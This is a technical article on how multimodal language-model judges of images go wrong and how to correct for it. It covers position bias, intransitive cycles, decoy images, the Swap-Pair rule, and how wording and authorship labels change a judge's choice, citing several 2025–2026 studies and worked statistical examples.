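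Newer models are not reliably better. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, October 2026) tested five judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each judge compared two edits of the same picture and could declare a tie. Repeating the identical question changed between 1.0% and 10.5% of decisions, depending on the judge, while swapping the images changed up to 60.9%. Both maximums are for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so random variation explains little of its instability when the images are swapped. Some of the 60.9% may be changes from a win to a tie, which the study also counts as unstable.

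Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable of the five models when the images were swapped, but its ratings of single images changed the most when the researchers added irrelevant details. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 agreed best with people but was third most stable under swapping, so a swap test is still needed even when a model agrees well with people.

Training a model to compare items reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge which of two videos looks better. One version answers directly, and it flipped its answer on 16.4% of about 2,500 pairs that experts had also judged. Another version writes out its reasoning first, and it flipped on 21.1%. UniRM, an earlier general-purpose reward model, flipped on 29.9%. On pairs from GenAI-Bench, all three flipped on 10% to 11%. The rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the model,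 and written reasoning didn't make AesRM more stable. These rates include random variation.

Order can also change a model's answer when it rates how similar two items are instead of picking a winner. In *PAIRBENCH*, Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the similarity of two images, or of an image and a caption, from 1 to 10 in both orders. The two scores differed by no more than one point for 91.5% of pairs with GPT-4o, 88.7% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75.1% with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model. Unreadable answers counted as failures, so some of these differences may reflect formatting. All three models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

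A project can get all three measures for its own judge by having it compare 200 pairs of images twice in each order. This takes only 800 questions and gives a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points on the flip rate.

### When the bias changes from pair to pair

With a b of 1, a judge that always gives its likelier answer flips only when d is between −1 and 1, so flips should occur mostly among close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this pattern with text. When GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two texts was easier to read, it chose the same text in both orders for 66% of close pairs and 96% of pairs that were far apart. The small model Gemma-3-4B was almost entirely indecisive on close pairs, but its answers on the other pairs were enough to produce a ranking about as good as those of much more consistent judges. A judge that flips often can therefore get the broad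 order right but be unreliable about the order of neighbours.

The direction of the bias can also vary by dataset. In the same study, when GPT-5.4-mini's answers flipped, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on one dataset and 3% on another.

The layout of the request can reverse the bias, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues found in another text-only study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026). They asked four models to choose between two summaries of a news article. Flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it did so for 7% and 26% of pairs. In both layouts it favoured the summary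 next to the article. Something similar could happen with images if the question moves from before them to after them, so a swap test should use the same layout as the real comparisons.

The summaries also show why repeats are necessary. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its answers between identical questions and flipped on 46% of pairs after a swap, so nearly all of its flips came from position. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% of its answers between identical questions and flipped on 24% of pairs after a swap, so more than half of its flips would probably have occurred without one.

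When a model chooses among several images, position bias can make its accuracy depend on where the correct image is. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, asked LLaVA-OneVision to find the one image out of eight that matched a caption. The model chose the seventh image 49% of the time and never chose the fourth. Its accuracy was 98.9% when the correct image was seventh and zero when it was fourth. When the model answered incorrectly, its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the input, could still peak at the correct image.

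An existing correction estimates how much the model favours each position on average and subtracts this from the logits. It failed here because the model's position preferences changed with the location of the correct image. Xian and colleagues instead estimated a separate pattern of preferences for each possible location and used the model's attention to decide which patterns to subtract. Their method requires access to the model's internals, and choosing among eight images is harder than choosing between two.

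Swapping two images and summing the log-odds for A avoids part of this difficulty, because b cancels if it is the same in both orders of a pair, even if it differs between pairs. The method fails if one image gains more from coming first than the other. Suppose d is 0.5, and the first slot adds 1 when A is in it but 3 when B is. The log-odds for A are then 1.5 and −2.5, and half their sum is −0.5, so B wins although d favours A. The error can't be detected from the two answers, because a judge with a d of −0.5 and a constant b of 2 would give the same log-odds.

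### What each remedy does to the scores

The table shows the main remedies applied to the earlier pair, where d = 0.5 and b = 1. A's true lead is 87 Elo points. The last two columns show the lead that a Bradley–Terry fit would approach after many questions about such pairs.

| Method | Questions per pair | Lead if answers vary at random | Lead if the judge always gives its likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
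| A always first | 1 | 261 | no finite fit |
| Random order | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | 69 | 0 |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 2 | 174 | no results left |
| Summed log-odds, halved | 2 | 87 | 87 |
| Position term in the model | 1 | 87 | no finite fit |

**Randomizing the order** takes the least compute of the remedies. It stops any image from gaining a systematic advantage, but it also moves the scores closer together. A wins 82% of the time in one order and 38% in the other, which averages 60% instead of the unbiased 62%. With a b of 3, the rates would be 97% and 8%, and the average of 52% would shrink A's lead from 87 points to 16. When each image has few comparisons, the order can also be uneven by chance. An image with three comparisons has a one-in-eight chance of being shown first in all of them, so it is better to show each image first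 about half the time than to leave the order entirely to chance.

In **two-order voting**, the program asks the model about each pair twice, once in each order. *GenArena* requires a winner each time and, if the answers conflict, records a tie, which counts as half a win for each image. On average this gives the same scores as random order, because a tie counts the same as one win each, but the scores are less noisy. In the example, the average of two answers has about 20% less variance if the program asks once in each order than if it picks the order at random both times.

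If the judge always gives its more likely answer, position bias sets the threshold for ties. A pair is a tie when d is smaller in size than b, and a win otherwise. If the results go into TrueSkill, its draw probability should include these ties, even though the judge never gave "tie" as an answer.

A stricter rule drops pairs whose two answers conflict. If answers vary at random, the odds that A wins both times rather than B are e^(2d), so b cancels. The fitted lead is twice the true one, but this doesn't change the order if the program treats all pairs the same way. However, the rule would drop 58% of the pairs in the example. With Qwen3.5's results in the study by Huang and colleagues, at most 39% of pairs would keep a winner. Most of the dropped pairs would also be close ones, which a ranking most needs to place neighbours.

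Judges that can declare ties also need a rule for pairs where they pick an image in one order and declare a tie in the other. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing image generators, counts this as a win for the chosen image, but treats opposite wins as a tie. A tie option can also make a judge look more stable than it is. When Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a tie option, with the article first, the share of pairs where it chose different images in the two orders fell from 27% to 13%. But in another 26% of pairs it declared a tie in only one order, so its answer changed in 39% of pairs in total.

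**Summing the log-odds** keeps information that hard votes discard. *Molmo's Favourite Image*, a personal project, used this method to rank 64 generated pictures with Molmo 7B-D, a small open model. It joined each pair of pictures into one image, compared the model's logits for "L" and "R", and repeated this with the pictures swapped. It then subtracted one set of logits from the other, which removes any constant preference for a side, and used a Bradley–Terry fit to produce the ranking. The subtraction gives 2d, so a program should halve the result before converting it to a probability. Otherwise, the 62% in the worked example would become 73%.

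On the MJ-Bench pairs, asking in both orders and combining the answers raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.7 points over asking once in a random order for the four judges with the largest position gaps. It didn't improve accuracy for the fifth judge, ur7. Asking in both orders also took twice as many calls, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from swapping the images and how much from asking a second time.

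The method needs the model's logits, which some commercial services don't provide. If a judge reasons before answering, its logits may also put nearly all the probability on one verdict, even when another round of reasoning could lead to a different one. In either case, the program can ask several times in each order and estimate the probabilities from the answers, but this takes many more model calls.

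**A position term** handles the bias during the calculation of the ranking. If image i comes first, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(i beats j) = θπᵢ / (θπᵢ + πⱼ),

where θ is e^b, or 2.7 in the example. The program estimates θ together with the strengths, much as sports models estimate home advantage. One question per pair is enough, provided that the order varies and the program records which image came first.

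This assumes more than summing the log-odds does, because a single b must fit all the pairs. The reversals between datasets and layouts suggest estimating θ separately for each attribute and each version of the request. The judge's answers also have to vary, because if the judge always chose the first slot, θ would be infinite and the strengths couldn't be estimated.

The choice between these methods depends partly on the budget. Giving each of 1,000 images 22 comparisons requires 11,000 pairs, or 22,000 questions if each pair is asked in both orders. The same number of questions could instead cover 22,000 different pairs, each asked once, with the order balanced across pairs and a position term in the fit. Giving each image more opponents helps if the model judges particular pairs inconsistently with its other answers, while asking in both orders helps if b varies widely. A program can also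 combine the methods by asking about each pair once, in balanced order, and then repeating the question in reverse order only where the fitted scores are close.

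## Cycles and the effect of other images

A judge can give the same answer in both orders for every pair and still not produce a ranking. If it prefers street A to B, B to C and C to A, no order of the three streets agrees with all its answers. If each image really has a single score, as Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill assume, a judge that makes no random errors will never produce such a cycle. Its choice between good images also won't depend on which worse images it sees with them. This follows from condition α, a requirement for rational choice named by the economist Amartya Sen. If w(S) is the winner from a set of images S, then after adding an image d,

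w(S ∪ {d}) = w(S) or d.

The new image may win, but it may not hand the win from A to B.

### Chance cycles and lasting cycles

Real judges make random errors, so a few cycles are normal. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares each pair once, the probability that three images form a cycle is

2π_Aπ_Bπ_C / [(π_A + π_B)(π_B + π_C)(π_A + π_C)].

The probability of a chance cycle is 25% for three equal images, 18% for strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and 8% for strengths of 16, 4 and 1. Chance cycles therefore occur mostly among images of similar strength, and they tend to disappear as the judge answers more questions about each pair.

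Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this pattern with text. They had two OpenAI models, both now old, compare answers from three chatbots to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a cycle for 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed widely in ability and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices formed a cycle for 21% to 23% of instructions however close the chatbots were in ability, not far below the 25% expected from guessing. Position bias only partly explained the cycles.

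A lasting cycle has a different cause, such as a judge using different criteria for different pairs. Suppose a judge decides which street is more attractive by its greenery, but looks at the buildings if the greenery differs by 10 percentage points or less. Street A is 40% green with run-down buildings, B is 30% green with average buildings, and C is 20% green with well-kept buildings. B beats A and C beats B because of their buildings, but A beats C because it is much greener. Repeating the comparisons produces the same cycle.

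A judge can use several criteria without producing a cycle. If it gave greenery and buildings fixed weights and added them up, each street would have a single score. The cycle arises because the deciding criterion changes from pair to pair. A panel can also produce a cycle when none of its members does. If three judges rank the streets A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. This can happen when a project pools answers from several models or simulated people.

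Repeating the three comparisons helps to distinguish a lasting cycle from one that arose by chance. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 12–3. If there were no lasting cycle, at least one of these winners would have a true win rate of 50% or less in its pairing, and would win 12 or more of 15 comparisons at most 1.8% of the time. This is good evidence for three images chosen in advance, but a search through hundreds of triples will turn up some such results by chance. The 1.8% figure also assumes that the answers are independent, which repeated answers from a nearly deterministic model are not.

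### Counting cycles

If the judge has compared every pair once without ties, the number of three-image cycles follows from the win totals alone:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2,

where sᵢ is the number of wins for image i. The first term counts all triples. In every triple that isn't a cycle, exactly one image beats the other two, and the sum counts these triples. If five images have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, there are 10 triples and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, so two triples are cycles.

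Among n images, the largest possible number of three-image cycles, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of three-image cycles in the judge's choices. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The table shows the average results for a judge that flips a coin for every pair.

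| Images | Triples | Most cycles possible | Cycles from coin flips | Coefficient from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 14 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 4,060 | 1,120 | 1,015 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 41,650 | 40,425 | 0.03 |

With many images, coin flips produce close to the maximum possible number of cycles, which is about a quarter of all triples. A report that "only 10% of triples are cycles" can therefore mislead, because 10% is 40% of the rate expected from guessing. A judge that chose the wrong image in 11% of pairs, however far apart the images were, would also produce about 10%. With few images, the coefficient is hard to interpret without the coin-flip figure, since guessing scores 0.50 with five images.

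The count also can't be used to distinguish random answers from a systematic cycle. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives an example with three equal groups that behave like rock, paper and scissors. Matches between groups follow the rules of the game, and a coin decides matches within a group. In a large tournament, a quarter of the triples are cycles, the same share as when a coin decides every match. Only repeating the questions would reveal the difference, because the results between groups would stay the same.

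A low number of cycles does not show that a judge is good. If a program always shows the images in the order of its file list, a judge that always picks the first image in each pair produces no cycles, and its ranking is the order of the file list. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning made pairwise judges of text more accurate but also gave them more cycles.

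*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) compared cycles with the stability of the final ranking. Three small language models decided which of two homeless households or emergency patients should have priority, using four sets of written records. Llama had the fewest cycles in all four sets. Qwen had the most in three of them, but its rankings changed the least in all four when the researchers repeated the procedure with a new random selection of pairs. A project therefore needs to measure both cycles and stability, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

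Pokharel and colleagues also show how to estimate the cycle rate when the judge has compared only some pairs. The estimate uses only triples in which the judge has compared all three pairs. With 1,000 images and 22 comparisons per image, there would be about 1,800 such triples. The pairs must be chosen at random, because a program that selects mostly close pairs will find more cycles.

They report that the cycle rate stayed flat as they added more items, whereas it falls in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores. The smaller sets were random subsets of the larger ones, and a random subset has the same cycle rate on average, whatever the judge does, so the flat rate isn't evidence that the language models depart from Bradley–Terry. The rate falls in the evenly spaced model because each new item makes the scale longer, which makes a typical pair easier to judge. In practice, a pilot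 with 30 random images, or 435 pairs, can be used to estimate the cycle rate for the whole collection.

Inconsistencies need to be counted differently when ties are allowed. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, the three results conflict without forming a cycle in the usual sense. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) calculates that four items can have at most two inconsistent triples without ties but four with them, so a coefficient based on the maximum without ties would be wrong for comparisons that allow them.

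### What a single score does to a cycle

A model with one score per image can't represent a lasting cycle. Suppose a judge compares three street images for attractiveness, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 100 comparisons to 50. Every image has 150 wins, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts an even result for each pair. TrueSkill would also place them close together, and each σ would keep falling as comparisons were added. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the streets were equally attractive and that the judge had no preference between them.

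A cycle with uneven margins can give a more misleading order. If A beats B by 140–10, B beats C by 90–60 and C beats A by 90–60, the win totals are 200 for A, 150 for C and 100 for B. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks them A, C, B, which contradicts the majority in two of the three pairs. The order A, B, C would contradict only one. The fitted model also predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, although A won 40% of their comparisons.

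To check for this in a larger set, a program can simulate the same comparisons many times from the fitted strengths and count the cycles in each simulation. If the real results contain many more cycles than the simulated ones, a single score per image doesn't fully explain them. The judge may be using several criteria, but position bias or errors that don't depend on how close the images are could also cause the extra cycles.

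If the same cycles persist when the comparisons are repeated in both orders, it makes sense to split the attribute. The judge could rank the streets once by greenery and once by the condition of the buildings, and the program could combine the two scores with fixed weights. The combined score can't produce cycles, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them. Even without cycles, splitting is worthwhile if different users would weigh the criteria differently, because the cycle count doesn't reveal weights that the judge applies consistently. Splitting requires a full set of comparisons for each attribute. If cycles are rare and only involve close images, it's better to spend the money on more comparisons.

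### Adding a worse image

People's choices often violate condition α. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment, in which people choose between two comparable brands and then again with a third brand added. The third is worse in every respect than one of the first two, but not than the other. Almost nobody should want the third brand, but adding it makes people more likely to choose the one that is better in every respect. Researchers call this the decoy effect, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job candidates.

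*One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, from November 2026, tested multimodal judges with images worse than both leading candidates. It used 300 prompts from HPDv2, a dataset in which people ranked nine generated images for each prompt. Each test set contained the three highest-ranked images, A, B and C, and a fourth slot for an added image. The judge saw all four at once and chose the one with the best match to the prompt and the highest overall quality.

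The added images were either low-ranked images for the same prompt or the lowest-ranked images for other prompts. Each added image had to be worse than both A and B by the judge's own answers, scoring at least one point lower when rated alone and losing to both in pairwise comparisons in either order. The team tried up to fifty such images in each set, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner was the same every time.

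A listwise choice can also change because of tiny, irrelevant differences in the input. To control for this, the team made an equal number of near-identical copies of one worse image, with slight changes in position, brightness and compression. The excess is the share of sets whose winner depended on which worse image was present, minus the share whose winner depended on which copy was present.

| Judge | Different worse images (%) | Near-identical copies (%) | Excess, in points (95% interval) |
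|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 9.0 | 31.1 (26.0 to 36.7) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.4 (17.4 to 27.4) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 (18.8 to 28.5) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3 | 18.1 | 27.2 (21.8 to 32.6) |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4 | 17.6 | 28.9 (23.0 to 34.7) |

The worse image itself almost never won. In one set, 34 of the 50 added images changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice from A to C, while none of the 50 copies did.

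The excess of 22 to 31 points comes from a search through up to fifty images, so it isn't the probability that one particular worse image changes the result. The team measured that probability separately by comparing the winner with and without a single added image. A worse image changed the winner in 19% to 27% of sets, depending on the judge. A near-identical copy of one did so in 19% to 26%, and a plain grey square in 15% to 22%. Any fourth image can therefore change the winner, and being worse has no special effect. Using worse images still matters because it rules out the explanation that the new image was a serious contender.

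The effect is also strongest for close decisions. Qwen3-VL-32B's excess fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points when the three candidates were the images that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth.

Reordering a group changed the winner even more often. The team shuffled 128 groups of eight images, each group generated from a single prompt, and Qwen3-VL-8B's winner changed in 62.5% of them. Repeating an identical request never changed the winner. These changes can matter to people. In another set of images, which people had rated on a five-point scale, the old and new winners differed by 0.48 points on average. For comparison, the best image in a group beat a random one by 0.62 points.

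The usual remedy is to ask about the same images in several orders and average the answers. With eight rotations, reordering changed the winner in 25.0% of groups, down from 62.5%. But averaging over four rotations did little to reduce the effect of adding worse images. The excess fell from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and rose from 22.4 to 24.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Averaging evens out the images' positions, but every request still includes the added image. Correcting for the model's preference for certain labels didn't help either, nor did stopping Qwen3-VL-8B from combining information across images while encoding them.

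Showing only two images at a time avoids the problem, provided that each comparison is a new request. If a program runs all its comparisons in one conversation, the earlier images remain in the model's input. This may matter because, in *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), attaching an image to a sentence changed about 15% of the labels that models gave the sentence, whether or not the image fitted it. The models' agreement with people stayed near 54%, so an accuracy test would not have shown the change.

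### The Swap-Pair rule

Even with separate requests, the method of counting can let a worse image change the winner. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* proposes a rule called Swap-Pair to prevent this:

1. Ask about every pair in both orders and add the two log-odds for the same image. The sum is the margin, and an image with a positive margin beats the other.
2. Remove every covered image. X covers Y if X beats Y and also beats everything that Y beats. Repeat until no remaining image covers another.
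3. Count wins among the remaining images, with half a win for a tie. If the leaders are level, add up each one's margins against the other leaders and choose the highest total.

For example, suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.5, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 3. The three images form a cycle with one win each, and none covers another. Their total margins are −2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

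Now suppose we add image D, which loses to A and B but beats C. If the program simply counted wins, A and B would have two each, and C and D one each. A would win the tie because it beats B by 0.5, so adding D would change the winner from B to A. Under the Swap-Pair rule, B covers D because B beats D and also beats C, the only image D beats. The program removes D before counting wins, and B wins as before.

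This works for any added image that another image covers, as long as the margins between the original images stay the same. If D beat the old winner and no image covered D, the result could change, and that would be reasonable.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the judge's probabilities lacks this guarantee. If A beats a poor image D with a probability of 99% and B beats it with a probability of 80%, adding D raises A relative to B. The Bradley–Terry winner changed in 20% of 13,500 artificial combinations of margins in which the added image lost every comparison. In the real test sets, with up to fifty added images each, it changed in 4% of sets for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if the images lie on one scale, how easily each beats D is evidence of its position on that scale. That evidence is too useful to discard when ranking a large collection with few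 comparisons per image, while Swap-Pair suits a final choice among a few candidates.

### How well it picks the best image

The team tested several methods on 256 new groups of eight generated images, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. They scored the image each method chose with HPSv2.1, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. A method scores 0% if its choices are no better than random and 100% if it always picks the image with the highest HPSv2.1 score. The last column uses the same scale, but with human ratings in place of HPSv2.1 scores and groups of nine images from another dataset.

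| Method | Calls for eight images | HPSv2.1 gain (%) | Human-rating gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each image alone | 8 | 43.1 | 31.0 |
| One listwise question | 1 | 47.5 | 27.6 |
| Listwise, average of all rotations | 8 | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| Pairs in one order | 28 | 47.7 | 30.7 |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 56.1 | 35.1 |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2 | 38.0 |

Swap-Pair did best on both measures. Its lead over counting votes in both orders was clear on HPSv2.1, but on human ratings the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 6.2 points. Most of the improvement over counting votes comes from using the summed log-odds. Counting wins with the same margins, without removing covered images, reached 62.7%. Removing covered images and then breaking ties at random gave 62.4%, so that step doesn't make the choice more accurate, though it does protect the winner from added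 images.

It also seldom matters for this judge, because in 95.7% of the groups one image beat all seven others, and both ways of counting then give the same winner. If coin flips decided the comparisons, one image would beat all the others in only 6% of groups.

Swap-Pair's main drawback is that it needs n(n − 1) calls, which is 56 for eight images and 9,900 for a hundred. A group of eight took 4.93 seconds, compared with 0.22 for one listwise question. If only the winner matters, the program can start with a likely leader and stop once that image has beaten all the others, which takes as few as 14 calls. This gave the same winners with 24.3 calls on average. The listwise average over eight rotations needs only 8 calls and is a reasonable alternative when the other candidates are fixed.

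All five judges in the main test have open weights and at most 38 billion parameters, and Swap-Pair needs their log-odds. The team also tested one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 120 sets, using three of the worse images that had most affected Qwen3-VL-8B. With these images, its winner changed in 15.8% of sets, compared with 20.0% with near-identical copies. Repeating the question without any other change gave a different winner in 18.3% of the sets tested that way. The images therefore had no detectable effect beyond this variation, but variation this large could hide a moderate effect.

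HPSv2.1 is also an imperfect measure of human preference. In the 128 groups used for the reordering test, it chose the same best image as PickScore, another model of human preferences, only 41% of the time. Swap-Pair made Qwen3-VL-8B's choices far more stable but only slightly closer to people's. On three-image sets ranked by people, the model's choice matched the human favourite in 70.1% of cases with Swap-Pair and 68.7% with a listwise question.

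## How wording and labels change the choice

A judge can choose the same image in both orders, produce no cycles, and still change its choice when someone rewords the question. Framing is any change to the text or marks around two images that leaves the images and the intended attribute unchanged. Examples include asking which street is "less safe" instead of "safer", adding the caption "made by AI", and telling the model to answer as an elderly woman.

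A change of wording counts as framing only if the question still asks about the same attribute. "More beautiful" and "better composed" ask about different attributes, and may rightly put the same photographs in different orders, because a carefully composed photograph can show an ugly street. It isn't always clear whether two wordings ask about the same attribute, so it helps to write a one-sentence definition of the attribute before collecting any comparisons and to check each wording against it.

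### Why swapping the images doesn't remove framing

In the earlier model of position bias, the log-odds of choosing A are the unbiased preference d, plus or minus the pull b towards the first slot. If the framing favours A by f, it does so in both orders:

d + f + b and d + f − b.

Averaging A's log-odds over the two presentation orders removes the position bias b but leaves d + f, where d is A's log-odds without the caption or position bias and f is the caption's effect. Suppose d is 0.5, b is 1, and a caption on A lowers its log-odds by 1.2. The log-odds in the two orders are then 0.3 and −1.7, which average −0.7. The caption therefore lowers A's chance of winning from 62% to 33%, and further swaps won't correct this.

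f depends only on the difference between the framing's effects on the two images. If a framing lowers every image's rating by the same amount, however large, f is zero and no choices change. Evidence from single-image ratings therefore shows that a framing can change scores, but not that it changes which image wins.

### The direction of the question

A program can test whether the direction of the question matters by asking about the same pairs with "Which place looks safer?" and "Which place looks less safe?", each in both image orders. A consistent model names opposite images for the two questions. If it names the same image both times, that image may be more striking. If d is how much safer the model judges A to be than B, in log-odds, and f is its pull towards naming A under either question, then the log-odds of naming A are d + f for "safer" and −d + f for "less safe". Half the difference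 between the two log-odds is d.

The model may also have ignored the word "less". In that case the log-odds are the same for both questions, and subtracting them gives zero. Pairs with an obvious answer help to separate the two explanations, because a mild bias towards striking images changes only close choices, while ignoring "less" changes obvious ones too.

Models may misread negated questions. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions about images, made by negating existing questions. The models did much worse on these than on the originals. As model size increased, performance first fell, then improved again only in the largest models. None of the questions involved comparing two images, but a model asked which of two images is "less safe" also has to understand the reversed wording.

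The clearest evidence on "more" and "less" comes from a text-only study. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 arithmetic problems comparing two people, for example by the hours each spent on a task. Six models had to answer "more", "less" or "equal". Each problem had 14 versions, which varied the comparative word, how the prompt introduced it and whether it came at the beginning or the end. The researchers measured how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong.

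Even with neutral wording at the beginning of the prompt, the models answered "more" in 26% to 93% of the cases where that answer was wrong. Adding "more" or "less" to the prompt generally made the models wrongly choose that word more often. Mentioning "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers from almost zero to as much as 94%. Writing out their reasoning reduced the models' errors, but less reliably when they had to return structured text, which many comparison programs use.

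The researchers collected the answers in May 2025 from models that are now old, and the results may not carry over to images. The possible answers were the same words that appeared in the prompts, so a model could repeat what it had just read, which a judge that answers "left" or "right" can't do. In image comparisons, wording would most likely affect ties, since a question that mentions "equal" might produce more of them.

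### One broad question or a list of criteria

A broad question such as "Which image is better?" leaves the criteria open. Listing criteria makes them explicit, but it can also change the attribute being judged. One can test for this by collecting human answers to the broad question, then comparing the judge's accuracy on the same pairs with and without the list.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) ran this comparison on generated and edited images. For pairs that people had already judged, a model wrote criteria that might explain their choices. The program kept only the criteria that led a model to choose the same image as people had, and merged them into one list. With this list, agreement with people rose by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points for three judge models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rose from 76.6% to 78.3% on one set of generated images.

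The gain may not come from itemising itself, because the list also carried information about what people had preferred. The study's results on position bias suggest that this information matters more. Without a list, the judges' preferences differed by 30 to 35 points between the two orders. A list written without labelled examples reduced the gap only slightly, to 28–32 points, while lists guided by human choices reduced it to about 9 or 10.

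On street images, scoring individual items didn't by itself raise average accuracy. In *UrbanAlign*, Zhang and colleagues compared asking GPT-4o a plain question with a method that scored both streets on several items, such as lighting and pavement condition. Averaged over the six Place Pulse qualities, accuracy was 56.7% for the plain question and 55.9% for the itemised method. The itemised method reached 72.2% only after the researchers fitted the items' weights to human votes.

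The averages don't show that the itemised method did better than the plain question on some qualities and much worse on others. For safe, beautiful, lively and wealthy, the itemised method averaged 63.4% and the plain question 58.6%. For boring and depressing, the itemised method averaged 40.9%, worse than guessing, and the plain question 53.0%. A likely reason is that a higher score on some items means less of the quality. Greenery was one of the items for "depressing", but the street with the higher greenery score was the more depressing one in only a third of pairs. The figures are rough, because ties counted as errors for the itemised method and each quality had only 83 to 260 test pairs. Anyone who adds up item scores should still check that a higher score on each item means more of the quality.

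### Statements about who made an image

A caption such as "made by AI" may change how beautiful an image seems, even when the image stays the same. *Toward an Account of Visual Aesthetic Experience in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Saridede, 2026), a Dartmouth College thesis, tested this with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models rated 100 artworks, half by people and half by AI, with equal numbers of abstract and representational works. They rated each work on liking, beauty, profundity, worth, narrativity and intentionality under four conditions. The prompt left the work's origin unspecified, asked the model to infer it, told the model to assume a human had made the work, or told it to assume an AI had.

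The models gave higher ratings to works they took to be human-made, especially for worth, intentionality and profundity. Gemini's ratings changed most with the stated origin. But whether a work was representational predicted high ratings more strongly and consistently than its origin. The thesis poster's summary reports no effect sizes, and the models rated images one at a time. If every image in a ranking has the same stated origin, much of the effect may cancel out, but stating an origin for only some images could reorder them.

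In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how much labels change the choice between two texts. They paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in many styles, with 30 GPT-4 versions in the same styles. In each pair, 556 people and 13 language models chose the passage that better matched the style. The passages appeared in random order, with no authorship labels, true labels or reversed labels.

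| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. In the notation above, the models' f is about 0.72, which gives the passage labelled as human a lead of roughly 125 Elo points. The effect was similar when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the models ran on deterministic settings. The same three conditions would work for images, although this test measured judgments of literary style rather than visual beauty. Averaging the log-odds from true and reversed labels also cancels f, if the labels have the same effect in both arrangements.

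Removing the labels doesn't remove beliefs about origin. Saridede's models did better than chance when they had to infer who made each work. People also associate quality with human authorship when nobody tells them the origin. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and named a favourite. For every picture, people who chose it as their favourite were more likely to believe that a human had made it. This doesn't show whether the belief caused the preference or resulted from it.

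### Captions, overlaid text and borders

Accidental labels such as watermarks, dates and borders are common in photograph collections, but only some of the images have them. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added such marks to 500 generated images and asked eight models how well each image matched its instruction. Writing the instruction on the image had the most consistent effect. It raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 1.64. Drawing boxes around objects raised the same average to 2.05.

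The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the original images with a second set they generated from the same instructions, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five subject areas, the original set won no more often than the new one. After the researchers marked the original images, that set won more often in all four. This is direct evidence that a mark can change the winner even when a program swaps the images and averages the answers. According to the paper's figure caption, the mark was the written instruction, but a footnote implies that it varied by subject and was usually a black border.

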